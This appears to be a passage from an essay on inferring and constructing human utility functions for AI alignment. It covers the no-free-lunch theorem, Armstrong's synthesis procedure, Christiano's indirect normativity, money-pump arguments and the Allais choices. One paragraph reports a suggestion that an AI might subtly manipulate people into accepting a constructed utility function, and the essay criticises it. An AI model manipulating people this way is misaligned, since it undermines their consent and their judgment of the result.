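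| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | Her actual action always scores lowest. |
| Indifferent: returns π for every reward function | 0 for every action | The planner ignores the reward. |

The same trick works on a sensible account of the person. Let (p, R) be the pair that best matches our judgments about what she wants and where she goes wrong. Define the opposite planner −p by the rule −p(R) = p(−R). Then

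−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

so a person with the opposite values and the opposite planner would behave identically. A helper who chose the wrong pair could do exactly what she least wants. The indifferent planner is even less informative, since it fits every reward function there is.

### Three buttons

Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* illustrates the problem with a simple machine, H. It can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and an outside observer can press a third, X. H starts by pressing B(0) once each turn. When the observer presses X, H switches to B(1), and when the observer presses X again, H switches back. H shuts off after a fixed number of turns.

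Suppose H runs for ten turns and the observer presses X once, after the sixth. H presses B(0) six times and B(1) four times. Three reward functions seem natural:

| Reward function | What it counts | H's score | What pressing X would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(0) | Presses of B(0) | 6 out of 10 | Someone forced H to act against its wishes, as brain surgery might. |
| R(1) | Presses of B(1) | 4 out of 10 | Someone freed H from an obligation that had held it back. |
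| R(2) | Presses of B(0) before X and of B(1) after it | 10 out of 10 | Someone changed what H enjoys. |

Only R(2) makes H fully rational, but that is no reason to prefer it unless we already assume H is rational. That assumption would often be wrong for people. A man who leaves his family to join a cult may have been manipulated, liberated or changed, and a method that always treated him as rational could never count him as manipulated.

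A commenter on the post objects that H has no values at all, just as a pen has none, even though pressing a button changes whether the pen leaves marks on paper. Armstrong answers that many human values work like H and its buttons, because considerations of doubtful relevance sway them. Another commenter suggests that a reward function is real only if the agent works by predicting the consequences of its actions and choosing the action that scores best, as a chess program does. Otherwise the reward function is a convenient description, like an Earth-centred model of the solar system with enough corrections added to fit the observations. That seems right about H, and it means that deciding what an agent values requires looking at how it works as well as what it does.

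### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measuring the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They show that this measure doesn't support the impression that it is simpler to say the woman wants to stay dry than to say she wants to get wet and fails in exactly the right way every time.

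Take the shortest program for the sensible pair (p, R). A few more lines make it apply p to R, which gives the policy π. A few more turn π into one of the three pairs in the first table, for example by defining a planner that always returns π. Writing K for the length of the shortest program, we get

K(constructed pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the length of the added lines. The sensible pair can therefore be simpler than its rivals by only a small amount. The opposite pair (−p, −R) differs from it by two minus signs, so simplicity hardly distinguishes them at all.

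The paper also argues that the sensible pair is probably much more complex than the three constructed ones, because it has to specify exactly how each bias works. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner must include the size of that effect and separate it from what people really think chocolate is worth. The constructed pairs only have to reproduce the behaviour. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has written down a sensible pair and measured its complexity. The proof also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible pair had a one-character name. But the problem of opposite values remains in any ordinary language, even if the measure of complexity includes running time as well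 as length.

### What further assumptions could do

The theorem shows that behaviour and simplicity together can't identify a person's values, but she could still have definite ones. So it doesn't prove the post's opening claim that humans have no values unless one makes strong assumptions about their rationality. Only someone who thinks values are just patterns of behaviour should conclude that there is no fact about which pair is hers.

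The theorem also leaves open whether further assumptions could settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann expect that modest "normative assumptions", about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, could help a great deal. They point out that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, which would be impossible if they relied on behaviour and simplicity alone. Armstrong later proposed building a utility function from such assumptions.

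Looking inside the agent is one way to do better. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, and only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he is betting as if he had them. Alice stays in. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he does hold them. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but we could tell them apart if we could read her algorithm. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when the chance is above a half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and stays in when the chance is below a half, she wants Bob to win. But this works only if we know which part of the algorithm represents her chance of winning, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

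Another assumption is that people learn from experience. One commenter on the post imagines a toddler choosing between a cupcake and a cricket. At first he eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time he reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. If we assume that people tend to get better at obtaining what they want, this is evidence that he prefers the cupcake. An anti-rational planner could produce the same fifty meals, so the inference depends on that assumption, but few people would refuse to make it.

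The problem remains if we ask what a person would choose after long reflection, because her policy already covers every situation, including one in which she has reflected for thirty years. The anti-rational planner accounts for her choices then as well as it does for her choices now. A defender of idealised values has to add the assumption that the person's choices after reflection reveal her values better than her current choices do. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann call for, and a fairly attractive one, but it still needs a defence, and it leaves open which kind of reflection to trust.

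### Whether values are preferences at all

All these arguments are about finding people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this starting point is a mistake. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which models people as roughly maximising a utility function, treats expected utility as the standard of rationality, and aims for AI systems to satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many.

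Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour commonly assume that the probability of a choice c is proportional to

exp(β · E[U(c)]),

where E[U(c)] is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one option is worth 2 and another 1, she picks the better one about 73% of the time when β is 1, and about 95% of the time when β is 3. This allows for mistakes, but only for random ones. Random mistakes would scatter the students' valuations of a mug. They wouldn't make sellers value it at more than twice as much as choosers.

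Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a better model of people's mistakes would not satisfy them. A woman may prefer to visit her sick neighbour because it would be kind, and the word "kind" both describes the visit and gives a reason to make it. A model that only assigns a number to the visit leaves out that reason. They suggest that AI systems should learn concepts like kindness, and that models of people should allow for values that people can't or won't trade off against each other.

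It also proposes that each AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, rather than to maximise its user's utility. There would be many systems with different standards, instead of one system trying to satisfy humanity's combined preferences.

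Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how common the preferentist approach is. They began with 576 papers that cite four influential works on training AI systems, kept the 94 that were centrally about values, and had two annotators read each one. They report that 79% of these 94 papers neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% use some form of utility maximisation. They recommend drawing on psychology and anthropology, and favour "thick" accounts that describe values as part of the life of a particular society.

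Some of these figures are less surprising given how the sample was chosen. The four starting works all concern training on human feedback, which usually means asking people which of two answers they prefer, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too. Some of the ratings were also unreliable. Annotators agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper based values on preferences or principles, but only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as static or changing. The study is good evidence that researchers in this area seldom say what they mean by values, but it can't show whether a properly worked-out preference-based account would be wrong.

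A defender of idealised preferences can accept much of this criticism. Quick ratings of a chatbot's answers are a poor guide to what people would want on reflection, and a reflective person can use concepts like kindness. That person's utility function would summarise the judgments they reached with those concepts, without replacing the reasons behind them. The defender can also ask what makes an agreement about social roles a good one. If people agreed to a standard for medical assistants because they had false beliefs about medicine, we would naturally ask what they would have agreed to if they had known the facts.

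This answer doesn't show that the judgments would be complete enough for a utility function. It also leaves a practical difficulty, because an adviser who had only a list of the woman's past rankings would not know what to do when a new neighbour needed a different kind of help. A function covering every possible situation would rank the adviser's options, but nobody could write it down without first understanding what she means by kindness.

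## The proposal to construct a utility function from conflicting preferences

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's behaviour does not determine their values. Armstrong concluded that if nobody can read a utility function off a person, someone will have to build one. The builder would start with the person's inconsistent preferences and combine them by rules that the person would mostly accept. Armstrong thinks many different functions would be adequate. He considers it dangerous to assume that a single correct one exists, because the moral theories that posit one give no workable method for finding it.

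He admits that people's preferences look nothing like a utility function, but he wants one for practical reasons. In a 2019 post, *A theory of human values*, he argues that events are likely to push an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility into doing so, so it would be better to start from a decent function than to drift into an arbitrary one. He also thinks utility functions are easier to extend to new situations than other kinds of goal.

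### Bacon and slimness

Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, lists four problems for anyone constructing a utility function from human values. Values are contradictory when firm opinions conflict, and underdefined when someone has no firm opinion and her answer depends on how the question is worded. They are changeable because social pressure, new roles and new information alter them, and manipulable because a skilled person or an advanced AI could alter them on purpose. One reader objected that contradictory values needn't be messy, since liking food and wanting to be thin could be two components of a single utility function. Armstrong's construction treats conflicting values in roughly this way.

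He set out a first version in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, also from 2018, using a man who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. A reward function R_b gives 1 if the man always indulges and 0 if he never does, and R_s gives the reverse. His values are statements he agrees with, such as "I like eating bacon". Each value v has a weight w(v) from 0 to 100 for how strongly he holds it. It also has an endorsement θ(v, R) from −1 to 1 for how far it supports or opposes counting the reward R. Each reward then gets the multiplier

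m(R) = max(0, Σ w(v) · θ(v, R)),

where the sum runs over all his values. His utility function is the sum of the rewards, each times its multiplier.

Suppose a man likes bacon with weight 40 and wants to be slim with weight 60, and each value fully endorses its own reward. Never eating bacon scores 60 and always eating it scores 40. If he also holds the value "I'm not worried about my weight", with weight 30 and an endorsement of −1 for slimness, the multiplier for slimness drops to 30 and always eating bacon scores higher. If the new value had weight 80, the sum would be −20, but the formula would set the multiplier to zero, because not caring about his weight doesn't mean he wants to be fat.

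The man's preferences about things he has never considered are harder to weigh. Armstrong adds the option of liposuction, which would let the man eat bacon and stay slim. The man would oppose it if its description began "lazy people can cheat by", and accept it if the description began "efficient people can optimise by". Armstrong would have an AI predict how much weight the man would give to avoiding liposuction in many possible futures, and use the average. The AI would count only futures in which he thinks about the matter and it doesn't manipulate him.

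Averaging over futures deals with path dependence without looking for the right path, but the result depends on which futures are included, and Armstrong says he has yet to define them fully. The average may also match the man's values in none of those futures. If he is equally likely to end up with a weight of 0 or 100, the AI will act on 50, a weight he won't hold in either case.

Predictions of this kind can also correct mistakes. If the man wants to be slim only because he thinks it will make him healthy, the AI can predict how he would react to becoming slim but no healthier, and shift the weight given to his preference for slimness to a preference for health.

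Values can also endorse or oppose each other, so adjusting their weights risks circularity. Armstrong puts the values in some order, adjusts each weight using only the values before it, and averages the results over every possible order. Suppose value A has weight 40, value B has weight 60, and each opposes the other at −0.5. With A first, A keeps 40 and B falls to 60 − 20 = 40. With B first, B keeps 60 and A falls to 40 − 30 = 10. The averages are 25 for A and 50 for B. Armstrong claims no deep insight for this rule and says he wanted one that always gives an answer.

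He aims for an adequate utility function. It must not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values. Any value she holds strongly must also strongly influence the function, unless her other values strongly conflict with it. He distrusts more elegant solutions, such as the theory that only pleasure and pain matter, because they become consistent by ignoring most of what people care about.

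### From mental models to a utility function

Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) introduces his fuller proposal, Research Agenda v0.9. An AI would do most of the work of inferring a person's preferences, while its designers would supply the assumptions and the method of combining them. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

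1. Find the person's partial preferences. These are comparisons within her own mental models that vary one thing and hold the rest fixed, such as wishing she were rich rather than poor.
2. Fill in missing comparisons by predicting her answers to short hypothetical questions.
3. Group similar preferences, and extend each group to cover every possible situation.
4. Put the groups on a common scale, weight them by how strongly she holds them, and add them up.
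5. Raise or lower the weights according to her meta-preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.
6. Let her preferences about the method, such as a liking for simplicity, change the method.
7. Check the result for disasters.

Mental models are part of how a person thinks, so the proof about behaviour does not apply to a method that uses them. Armstrong acknowledges that the designers choose to assume these comparisons are the person's preferences. The hypothetical questions must be short because a long discussion could create the preference it was supposed to reveal.

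Extending preferences to every situation may be the most difficult step. A reader told Armstrong that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this. Some concepts also combine features that no longer occur together in unfamiliar settings. Someone who prefers "natural" products may really want healthy, traditional and non-polluting ones, and Armstrong would extend those preferences instead. He later worked on this problem under the name of concept extrapolation, and the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses whether such extensions are unique.

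Partial preferences can also be circular. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* gives the example of someone who thinks that Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. A contributor to *Inferring utility functions* describes handling such cases by picking the utility function closest to the person's preferences. Suppose Maria's circular preferences among the three flats are equally strong and we measure closeness by squared error. The best function then gives all three flats the same score, as if she were indifferent, although she has a preference between every pair. If she instead prefers quiet to large with strength 3, large to cheap with strength 2 and cheap to quiet with strength 1, the quiet flat comes out one point ahead and the other two tie, even though she prefers large to cheap. The contributor doubts that this method is right for highly inconsistent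 preferences, and Maria's ties are a good reason for the doubt.

Meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences but don't automatically override them. In Armstrong's example, a vague wish to live up to some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. This partly answers Carlsmith's doubt about giving such wishes special authority. It also means that a man who hates his neighbour fiercely, and only mildly wishes he didn't, keeps most of his hatred, which Armstrong accepts. His procedure removes preferences that rest on false beliefs, but it will still give a bigot a bigoted utility function, and he says the result is not a reflective equilibrium.

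### Why add the preferences up?

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that gives one reason to combine preferences by adding them. He wanted to combine the preferences of different people, but the mathematics also applies to one person with conflicting concerns.

Suppose Sana can pursue her career, stay at home with her family, or do some of each. Let u₁ score these options by her career alone and u₂ by her family life alone. Harsanyi's theorem, applied to her, has three assumptions:

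1. Her preferences as judged by each concern alone satisfy the four axioms, with known probabilities, so u₁ and u₂ represent them.
2. Her overall preferences also satisfy the four axioms, so some function U represents them.
3. If two options are equally good by both concerns, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good by both and better by one, it is better overall.

It follows that

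U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + b

for some positive weights a₁ and a₂ and some constant b.

By the third assumption, an option's overall utility U depends only on its scores on u₁ and u₂. A fair coin toss between two options has an expected score halfway between theirs on u₁, on u₂ and on U. So any option whose scores on u₁ and u₂ are halfway between those of two others must also be halfway between them on U. This always holds only if U is a weighted sum of u₁ and u₂, plus a constant.

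| Option | u₁ (career) | u₂ (family) | u₁ + u₂ | 3u₁ + u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Family | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

With equal weights, Sana should choose the compromise. If we triple the scale of u₁, she should choose the career. But tripling the scale doesn't change the preferences that u₁ represents, because its unit is a convention, as it was for Karim's two end points. The theorem therefore gives the form of Sana's utility function but not the weights. The compromise is the single best option only if each weight is less than one and a half times the other.

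The theorem rules out some rankings. A coin toss between the career and the family scores 5 on both scales, and the compromise scores 6 on both, so whatever the weights, the compromise must rank above the toss, and the two extremes cannot both rank above the compromise.

The theorem is weak evidence about what people value, because its second assumption is what's in dispute. If Sana's values are incommensurable, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think some values may be, she has no complete ranking for U to represent. She might also want to give each concern a fair chance by tossing a coin, like the mother with one treat. But a builder can require coherence in what they build, and then it doesn't matter whether Sana's preferences were coherent beforehand.

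For preferences about what kind of person to be, Armstrong suggests replacing addition with a smooth minimum, which roughly gives an option the lowest of its scores. The compromise then gets 6 and the extremes get 0, and the compromise still wins if we triple u₁. But unlike with addition, the choice of zero point can change which option wins. If we add 10 to every score on u₁, the lowest scores become 0 for the career, 10 for the family and 6 for the compromise, so the family wins. Armstrong proposes using the person's own idea of the status quo to set the zero point.

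The rule can also violate Harsanyi's third assumption. It would rank a dull job that scores 1 on both scales above a coin toss between career and family, even though the toss averages 5 on both scales, because each result of the toss has a lowest score of 0.

The builder has even less to go on if Sana can only rank the options. Her rankings would be the same if the compromise scored 1 on each scale, and then equal weights would make it the worst choice. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 covers rules that combine several rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive ranking. Arrow wanted such a rule to work for any combination of rankings, to put X above Y whenever every ranking does, and to order X and Y based only on how the rankings order those two. He proved that any rule meeting these conditions always follows the strict preferences of one particular ranking,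 so either career or family would decide everything for Sana. The builder can avoid this by giving points for each place in a ranking, but then adding a third option can reverse the order of the other two. Amartya Sen showed in 1970, and a commenter on *A theory of human values* suspected, that information about strength of preference helps only if strengths can be compared across concerns, so the builder still needs weights.

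### The builder's choices

Critics can fairly say that a function built this way reflects the builder's choices as much as the person's preferences. Armstrong concedes much of this. He calls several of his choices "somewhat arbitrary", including how strong a meta-preference must be before it seriously changes the method. He also accepts that there is no principled way to trade one preference off against another. The builder can rule out any option that an alternative beats on every preference, but which of the remaining options is chosen depends on how the preferences are weighted. When he worked through a simple case in *Full toy model for preference learning*, he suspected there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than his own.

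He replies that the choices only have to lead to an adequate outcome. He compares his method to a sketch of a racing car with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor. An AI guided by the person's own meta-preferences would finish designing the method and might change most of it. He also expects the person's preferences to provide some protection, because a strong preference against killing everyone is one of the preferences being summed.

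This reply works for Sana if she would regard losing either her career or her family life as a disaster. Then only the compromise is adequate, and any builder who weights the two concerns about equally will arrive at it. But if she could live with any of the three outcomes, almost any weights are adequate, and the builder's choice of weights determines how she spends her life. Armstrong also has no full definition of a terrible outcome, and he points out that anyone who had one could use it as a utility function.

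In the discussion of *A theory of human values*, one commenter worries that the compromise could be terrible. If a moral theory such as utilitarianism is true, a synthesis that gives it control of only a small share of the universe's resources would waste almost everything. Armstrong says he would defer to anyone with compelling reasons for such a theory, but thinks it very unlikely that anyone has them. The commenter also objects that many people have terrible meta-preferences. In those cases, Armstrong would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That may be wise, but it requires the builder to judge which preferences to trust, which is what the critics objected to.

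It is also unclear how far people would accept the rules. Armstrong expects that a philosopher who wanted to find his values by doing philosophy would be only half satisfied, and would say something like "I can kinda see why that was built". Others would reject any account of their preferences simply because it came from a machine. Armstrong suggests involving them in the construction, or, if we were confident that the result was safe, that an AI might subtly manipulate them into accepting it. Readers were right to object to the manipulation, because acceptance gained that way would be no evidence that the rules were acceptable.

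### Defining utility by a simulated deliberation

A builder who doesn't want to choose the weights could leave them to the person. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposes a precise way to do this. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises it, the builder first makes a mathematical model of one human brain, then specifies an environment in which that brain would spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The utility function is whatever the simulated person comes up with. Christiano's environment includes a computer with unlimited computing power, so the person could create pleasant surroundings and a community of colleagues before starting work. In the simpler version in *Indirect decision theory*, the utility of a possible world is how good one would judge it to be after idealised reflection.

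The definition is precise even if nobody runs the simulation, just as the number of primes below 2^(2^100) is definite but hard to calculate. Christiano hopes that an AI could reason about what the deliberation would conclude without running it. For example, the AI might work out that torturing people would score badly, even if it knew little else about the answer.

The output has the right form because Christiano stipulates it. Strictly, the process ends in a single number, which the AI then tries to make as high as possible. This shows that someone can specify a goal of this form without first listing what people value, but not that anyone's reflected values are coherent. Suppose the process asked Leila to score the clarinet and the law, and after centuries of thought she still had no preference between them. She would have to enter two numbers anyway, which would hide the gap in her preferences.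 A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary of the proposal, asks why a real number should be enough to express what matters.

The stipulation doesn't make the result unique or trustworthy either. Another commenter points out that the simulated person's early decisions about his surroundings could influence all his later ones. Christiano agrees that the person's values might change. For instance, someone who found himself with an infinitely powerful computer would realise he was hypothetical, and might start to care more about hypothetical people. If he turned out to be selfish, he might tell the AI to benefit him instead of anyone outside the simulation.

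The AI might also fail to understand its goal. One commenter imagines replacing the brain data in the definition with a scrambled code that only an enormous search could undo. The definition would be as exact as before, but the AI could not use it to work out that torture is bad.

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano has formalised how to hand the problem to simulated people but left them to extrapolate the values. He would largely agree. He argues that people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on surviving it and delegate what philosophy they can to someone with more time. He doesn't consider the proposal an adequate solution to controlling AI, and claims only that, as far as he knows, it was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible". Under his proposal, the builder no longer sets the weights directly but still chooses whose brain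 to model and what environment to put it in, and either choice could change the resulting weights.

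## Whether incoherent preferences are a mistake that reflection must correct

Someone who builds a utility function can decide that it will be coherent, but the claim that reflection ends in one requires that a person who noticed her preferences broke one of the four axioms would regard this as a mistake and correct it. The usual argument that she would is the money pump, which works much better against some kinds of incoherence than others.

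### Circular preferences

Rosa is choosing whether to spend a week in Wales, Sicily or Iceland. She cares about cost, novelty and scenery, and she prefers one holiday to another if it does better on at least two of the three.

| | Cost | Novelty | Scenery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wales | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Sicily | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Iceland | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Rosa prefers Wales to Sicily, Sicily to Iceland, and Iceland to Wales. Unlike Maria, whose circular preferences among the flats came from a bad night's sleep and some missing facts, Rosa is well rested and knows all she needs to know. Her circular preferences follow from a rule that sounds sensible for comparing any two holidays.

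Suppose she holds a voucher for Wales. A travel agent offers to swap it for Iceland for $10, and she agrees, since she prefers Iceland and $10 is too little to change her mind. He then offers Sicily in place of Iceland, and finally Wales in place of Sicily, charging $10 each time, and she accepts both. She ends up with her original voucher and has lost $30.

If Rosa knows what the agent is planning, she can avoid this by reasoning backwards. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with Wales and $30 less. Refusing the second leaves her with Iceland and $10 less, which she prefers. She therefore takes the first swap and stops, having paid $10 for a holiday she likes better than the one she had.

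Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, answers with a different series of offers, which he and Włodek Rabinowicz devised. Rosa again starts with Wales, and accepting any offer ends the dealings:

1. She pays $10 and keeps Wales.
2. She swaps Wales for Sicily, free of charge.
3. She swaps Wales for Iceland, free of charge.

At the third offer she would take Iceland. The second offer is therefore a choice between Sicily and Iceland, and she would take Sicily. So at the first offer she must choose between Sicily and paying $10 to end up with Wales. She prefers Wales even at that price, so she pays $10 to keep a voucher that she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. This time her foresight causes the loss. If small sums never change which holiday she prefers, she would pay over a million dollars in a longer series of such offers.

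Rosa might resolve at the start to refuse every offer, but at the third she would have to turn down Iceland while holding Wales. If she still prefers Iceland, she is acting against her own preference. Otherwise, she has escaped by giving up one of her circular preferences, which Gustafsson counts as a success for the argument because it was meant to challenge those preferences.

Few people meet a travel agent like this one. But circular preferences cause trouble in an ordinary travel shop too, because whichever of the three holidays Rosa books, she prefers another. This is probably a better reason to reconsider than the pump, since it arises whenever all three are available. She could repair her preferences by scoring each holiday on the three criteria and adding up the scores, but she would have to decide how much money a point of scenery is worth, which her present rule doesn't specify.

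### Unranked options

Leila doesn't have Rosa's problem. She has no preference between the clarinet and the law, so neither is worse by her standards and she can choose either. The argument against her concerns what could happen over several choices.

Leila prefers the clarinet post (A) to the same post with $10 a year less pay (A−), but she doesn't rank the law job (B) against either. She starts with an offer of A, which she can swap for B, and she can then swap B for A−. Neither swap goes against her preferences, so she might make both and end up with A− when she could have had A. But she might equally well refuse one of them, so her preferences don't force her into a loss, whereas Rosa's required her to pay.

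AI researchers disagree about how much this matters. John Wentworth once described an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom when it has mushroom, so it never trades, and he saw nothing wrong with it. In *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, he reverses this view and argues that incomplete preferences lead to losses like Leila's.

Gustafsson has a version that is meant to force the loss. Leila again starts with the clarinet post at full pay, and goes on to the next stage only if she declines:

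1. She can settle for the clarinet post at $10 a year less.
2. She can settle for the clarinet post at $20 a year less.
3. She can take the law job at full pay.
4. She must choose between the clarinet post at full pay and the law job at $10 a year less.

At the fourth stage she has no preference, so she might take the worse-paid law job. Declining at the third stage therefore risks losing $10 a year and offers nothing she prefers to the law job, so she would take the law job there. At the second stage she has no preference between the clarinet at $20 less and the law job she would get by declining, so she might take either. Declining at the first stage therefore risks losing $20 a year instead of $10, and again offers nothing she prefers to the first offer. If Leila is cautious, she accepts the first offer and ends up earning $10 a year less in a post she could have kept at full pay.

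The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks she can avoid all such losses by never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. By the fourth stage she has turned down the law job at full pay, so she won't take it at lower pay, and she chooses the clarinet. By the second stage she has turned down the clarinet at $10 less, so she won't accept it at $20 less. Since she won't end up with either, she has no reason to settle at the start.

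Thornley also argues that the rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. Suppose she had turned down option A, and the rule then barred X because she liked it less than A, leaving only Y, which she liked even less than X. By transitivity, she would also like Y less than A. She would have foreseen that turning down A left her only with options she liked less, so she would have kept A.

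In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns this into theorems. Under his rule, an agent at each point considers the plans it now finds acceptable and picks any that was not worse, at an earlier point, than another of those plans. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss, whether its preferences require or merely permit it. He proves that agents who follow his rule and reason backwards are invulnerable, even when they are uncertain about what will happen. Instead of full transitivity, the proofs assume only that no cycle of preferences and indifferences contains a strict preference, which excludes Rosa but not Leila.

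One objection to such rules is that they make the right choice depend on the past. Imagine two women with Leila's preferences, each choosing today between the law job and the clarinet post at $10 less. One turned down the better-paid clarinet post yesterday, so the rule requires her to take the law job, while the other may take either. Gustafsson thinks only the options a person can still reach should matter, because yesterday's offer is a sunk cost. Breaking the rule would then not be irrational, so he concludes that Leila should guard against breaking it, even if she is certain that she won't.

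That would be a strange precaution for someone who knows she keeps to her rules. Ignoring sunk costs is good advice for a person who would otherwise act against her present preferences, such as someone who sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. But Leila has no preference between the options that remain, so she has to pick by some other means, and remembering what she turned down protects her better than tossing a coin. Gustafsson may be right that rationality doesn't require the rule, but Leila can keep her gap without loss just by following it.

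Another objection is that the rule in effect makes her complete her preferences. After enough choices, an observer might find that she always acts as if she ranked the law above the clarinet. Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will eat the hay, but it could just as well have set off for the water. He also proves that when agents have not foreseen every choice, the rule never completes their preferences unless new options appear, and even then only up to a limit. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the proposal just moves all the completing to the first moment, when the agent picks its plan.

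The commenter is right that Leila may behave from then on like someone with a complete ranking, but that ranking would depend on which plan she happened to pick. Before she picked, an adviser looking for her utility function would have found only several functions that ranked the plans differently, and reflection would have given her no reason to choose among them.

Gustafsson's case for the whole of expected utility theory depends on completeness, because his arguments for full transitivity, the standard form of independence and continuity all assume it. His money pumps against cyclic preferences like Rosa's and against the most famous violation of independence do not require completeness.

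### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices between lotteries. They are easiest to compare as draws from a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 makes them rich for certain. They also prefer L4 to L3, because they will probably win nothing either way and a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million.

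No utility function for money fits both preferences. If L1 has higher expected utility than L2, then

u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.89·u($1m) + 0.01·u($0),

and subtracting 0.89·u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0).

If L4 has higher expected utility than L3, then

0.10·u($5m) + 0.90·u($0) > 0.11·u($1m) + 0.89·u($0),

and subtracting 0.89·u($0) gives

0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0) > 0.11·u($1m),

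which contradicts the earlier result. The table shows where independence comes in. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery a person takes, and the two pairs differ only in what those tickets pay.

Leonard Savage gave the common answers when he first met a problem of this kind, though they broke an axiom of his own theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he describes setting out the lotteries by ticket number and seeing that his choice made no difference if one of the last 89 tickets was drawn. If one of the first eleven was drawn, both pairs offered the same choice, between a sure prize and a ten-in-eleven chance of a prize five times as large. He preferred the sure prize, so he switched from L4 to L3. His first answers still attracted him, but he regarded the switch as correcting an error.

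This is what the argument for idealised utility functions predicts. But Savage did more than make his preferences coherent, since switching from L1 to L2 would also have done that. He chose between the two changes by asking himself a simpler question and trusting his answer. Because he was defending his own axiom, his example is weak evidence about what other people would do, and experiments are needed to find that out.

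Lara Buchak defends the common answers in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She thinks that a person has to settle how much she values each prize and how likely it is, and also how to trade a chance of doing better against the danger of doing badly. Expected utility theory fixes the last of these for everyone. On Buchak's theory it is up to the person, within limits. For prizes x₁, x₂ and x₃, from worst to best, the value of a lottery is

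u(x₁) + r(p₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)·[u(x₃) − u(x₂)],

where p₂ is the chance of getting at least x₂, p₃ is the chance of getting x₃, and the function r represents her attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that she is not sure to get.

Suppose Nora is cautious in this way, and her utilities for $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2.

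| Lottery | Expected utility | Buchak's value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| L3 | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| L4 | 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.0200 |

In the last column, she prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. She can agree with Savage that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same within each pair but deny that this lets her ignore them. In the first pair, those tickets make L1 completely safe, and nobody can see that safety by looking at one ticket at a time, because it is a feature of the whole lottery.

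Gustafsson argues that such preferences also expose her to a loss. Suppose a fair coin will give Nora L2 if it lands heads and L3 if it lands tails. After the toss, a trader will offer, for $2, to replace L2 with L1 or L3 with L4, and she would accept either offer. So if she waits, she can expect an even chance of L1 or L4, less the $2. An even chance of L1 or L4 gives her a 45% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 5% chance of $5 million, the same chances she has already. If the trader offers before the toss to go away for $1, she should pay him, although she could have paid nothing by refusing all his offers.

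Buchak and others reply that a person in this position doesn't really have the option of refusing everything, because she can't control now what she will choose after the toss. Gustafsson answers that her own preferences put that option out of reach. That is true, but Nora is better placed than Rosa. Nora can rank any set of lotteries and pick the best, and she loses money only when someone splits a gamble into stages and trades with her in between. She might decide that being able to care about safety is worth losing an occasional dollar.

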